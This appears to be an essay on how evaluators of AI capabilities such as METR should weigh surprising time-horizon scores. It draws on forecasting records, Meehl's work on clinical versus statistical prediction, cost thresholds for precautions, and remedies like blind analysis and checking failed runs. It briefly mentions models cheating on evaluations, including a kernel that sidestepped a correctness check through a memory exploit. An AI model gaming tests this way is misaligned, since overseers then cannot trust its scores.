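On January 14, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. On March 5, after the Opus 4.6 result, she raised her guess to over 100 hours for the kind of software tasks in METR's suite. She said it was no longer very plausible that, after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

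METR's November update is the closest thing to an outcome for these forecasts. According to Faisal, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, but the outcome was at her 80th percentile and so not very surprising. An informal poll of about ten METR employees also did fairly well, giving a 29% chance that the horizon would pass 32 hours. Cotra's March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. These comparisons are inexact because METR now uses different tasks. Cotra had doubted that her colleagues could write long enough tasks of the old kind.

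Forecasts can run high for other measures too. Naam found that at 80% success, horizons from work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. By September, the horizon forecasters had derived from benchmark scores was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes.

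The record therefore doesn't support assuming that a surprisingly high benchmark score is wrong. It is a better reason to expect a wider range of scores, both higher and lower, so that fewer correct results are surprising.

### When judgement should override a measurement

Psychologists have studied this question since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared experts' predictions of outcomes such as a patient's recovery or a prisoner's return to crime with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one of about 20 studies.

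Later reviews confirmed this, though the advantage was modest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the advantage at 13% in a 2006 review of predictions about mental health. In Grove's review, the experts fell further behind when they had interviewed the person they were assessing. An interview is the nearest equivalent to hands-on use of a model, and it seems to have increased the experts' confidence more than their knowledge.

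Meehl allowed one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. The broken leg is a definite fact that the formula doesn't include, and everyone knows it will keep him from going.

However, experts see too many exceptions to a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that when experts are free to overrule a formula, they overturn more correct predictions than incorrect ones. If a formula is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question, someone who overrules it at random will be wrong in 80% of those cases. To improve on the formula, they have to pick cases in which it is wrong more than half the time.

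Sakana's memory exploit was a broken-leg case because it was a definite fault in the code, the speed-up didn't account for it, and a kernel that avoids the correctness check has no valid score. A feeling that a model is worse than its score suggests doesn't qualify, because nobody knows how often such feelings are right.

The shortage of long tasks in METR's suite is harder to classify. It is a definite fact with a known effect on the interval. But the professor's broken leg makes a trip to the cinema unlikely, while the shortage only means that METR can't use the suite to rule out a long horizon. METR could therefore cite the shortage to call the 20-hour upper bound uninformative, but needed other evidence to say that a horizon above 20 hours would be surprising.

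Meehl's findings transfer only partly to such a case. Researchers built the formulas in his studies from people whose outcomes they knew, then used them on similar people. METR's curve is in a comparable position for one-hour tasks, where the data include plenty of passes and failures, so a staff member's impression shouldn't override it there. But the upper bound for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is far beyond the longest task in the suite, and the studies of clinical prediction give no reason to trust a formula that far from its data.

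They give no reason to trust the impression either. METR's staff had few, if any, past cases in which they had watched a model attempt 66-hour tasks and then learned whether it had the ability. A second formula may be a better alternative to a saturated suite than an expert's opinion. For example, the line relating Epoch's index to time horizons gave about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 without relying on anyone's impression of the model.

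### What each mistake costs

An evaluator who wrongly dismisses a dangerous capability may leave a developer without safeguards it needs. Wrongly announcing one can delay a useful model, push rivals to hurry and make people less inclined to believe the next warning. If M is the cost of missing a real capability and F the cost of a false alarm, precautions are worth taking when the probability p of the capability satisfies

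p·M > (1 − p)·F, therefore p > F/(F + M)

The threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2% if it is 50 times as bad.

At thresholds this low, weak evidence can change the decision. For example, a safeguard might be intended for models with a horizon above 20 hours and have a cost ratio of 50. A rough reading of Opus 4.5's interval gives a 2.5% chance that its horizon is that long, which is enough to require the safeguard. Three passes on six hypothetical off-suite tasks would be weak evidence, but they would lower the chance to about 1.5%, and the safeguard would no longer be required.

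A real threshold of this kind, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's safety policy, came up in November 2026. Anthropic meets it when its models' overall capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors in its filing to go public that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company had already met it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text.

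The developer has reasons to want a high score to be accurate, but also to want it to be wrong. Faster progress appeals to investors, but crossing a safety threshold can bring obligations and delays. The developer may therefore welcome the score in a product announcement and look for faults in it when writing a risk report, while its rivals have the opposite interests.

The evaluator isn't neutral either, because doubting high results is safer for its reputation. Users will soon find out if it announces a capability that the model doesn't have, but if it dismisses a real one, people may not notice for months, or may never trace the harm back to the evaluation. Evaluators also need developers to give them access. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact the non-public evidence behind them. Naam called the redactions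 irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

Evaluators should account for the harm of errors in either direction when they set the threshold for acting on an estimate, where readers can see and dispute their reasoning. An evaluator who instead lowers the estimate to avoid a false alarm, or raises it to be safe, makes part of the decision for everyone without telling them.

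### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to write down a prediction before seeing the score. Cotra's January forecast had percentiles and a date, so anyone can see how far off it was. METR's staff could do the same for each new model and agree on which checks to run if the result falls outside their range. If they predicted 2.5 to 8 hours for Opus 4.5, for instance, a result of 1.5 hours would get the same checks as one of 12 hours. METR did say it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours, but it published that statement together with the estimate, so readers can't tell what its staff had expected beforehand.

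Written predictions don't correct a bias that all the staff share. If they all rely on the same trend, they will all be surprised by the same results. But after ten or twenty models, the staff can look back at their predictions and check whether their surprise was usually justified.

Blind analysis goes further by hiding the result until the analysts have finished. In the early 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, using a calculation that depended partly on an angle in his apparatus. He asked the machinist to make the angle about 340 degrees, and measured it exactly only after finishing the rest of the work. Until then he couldn't know whether his result agreed with anyone else's. Particle physicists now often add a secret number to their data for the same purpose.

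The method would suit time horizons well. Someone outside the analysis picks a secret factor k for each model, perhaps between one third and 3, and multiplies all the task lengths by it. The curve then becomes

p = σ(β(log(kh) − log(kt))) = σ(β(log h − log t))

The factor cancels, so the curve fits equally well with the same slope, but the horizon and both ends of its interval are k times too long. The analysts can see that the upper bound is four times the central estimate, which is a good reason to want more long tasks, but they can't tell whether the horizon is 5 hours or 15. They learn k only after deciding how to treat cheating and which curve to use.

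Reviewers who read the transcripts would still see how well the model did, even if its name were hidden. Blinding can also hide a useful warning, such as a speed-up beyond the hardware's limit. Analysts should be free to make further checks after they learn the result, as long as they report which checks they added.

The most direct remedy is to check low results as carefully as high ones, because people tend to find the errors they look for. On SWE-bench Verified, METR's maintainers mostly looked for bad code that had passed, while OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject good code. Both groups found many such errors, so someone who read only one of these studies would get a one-sided view of the benchmark's errors.

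METR's description of its process has a similar imbalance. Several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating, while for failures METR mentions token limits and repairs to the tasks or infrastructure. It could also draw a random sample from each group. Say a model passes 70% of its runs, and reviewers find that 4% of the sampled passes were cheating and 6% of the sampled failures were really successes:

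checking passes only: 0.70 × 0.96 = 67.2%

checking both: 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 69.0%

Most of the apparent drop disappears once evaluators check the failures too. The samples have to be large, because a sample of 50 failures with three errors could easily have had one or six. Evaluators with little time can check fewer successes and fewer failures, which leaves more errors in the record but doesn't bias it.

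Finally, evaluators can publish the raw number beside their judgement, so readers can disregard the judgement if it turns out to be wrong. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by reporting a separate time horizon for each way of treating cheating, and it keeps a dated list of changes to its chart. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included diagnostics and robustness checks with METR's November results.

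Many people will repeat a headline number without the doubts published beside it, but publishing both is still better than adjusting the number. In December, METR published the full interval for Opus 4.5 along with its reasons for doubting the upper end. When the larger task suite came out in January, readers could see how far the upper bound had fallen. If METR had cut the interval off at ten hours because its staff didn't believe higher values, the January bound of about 12 hours would have looked like an increase.
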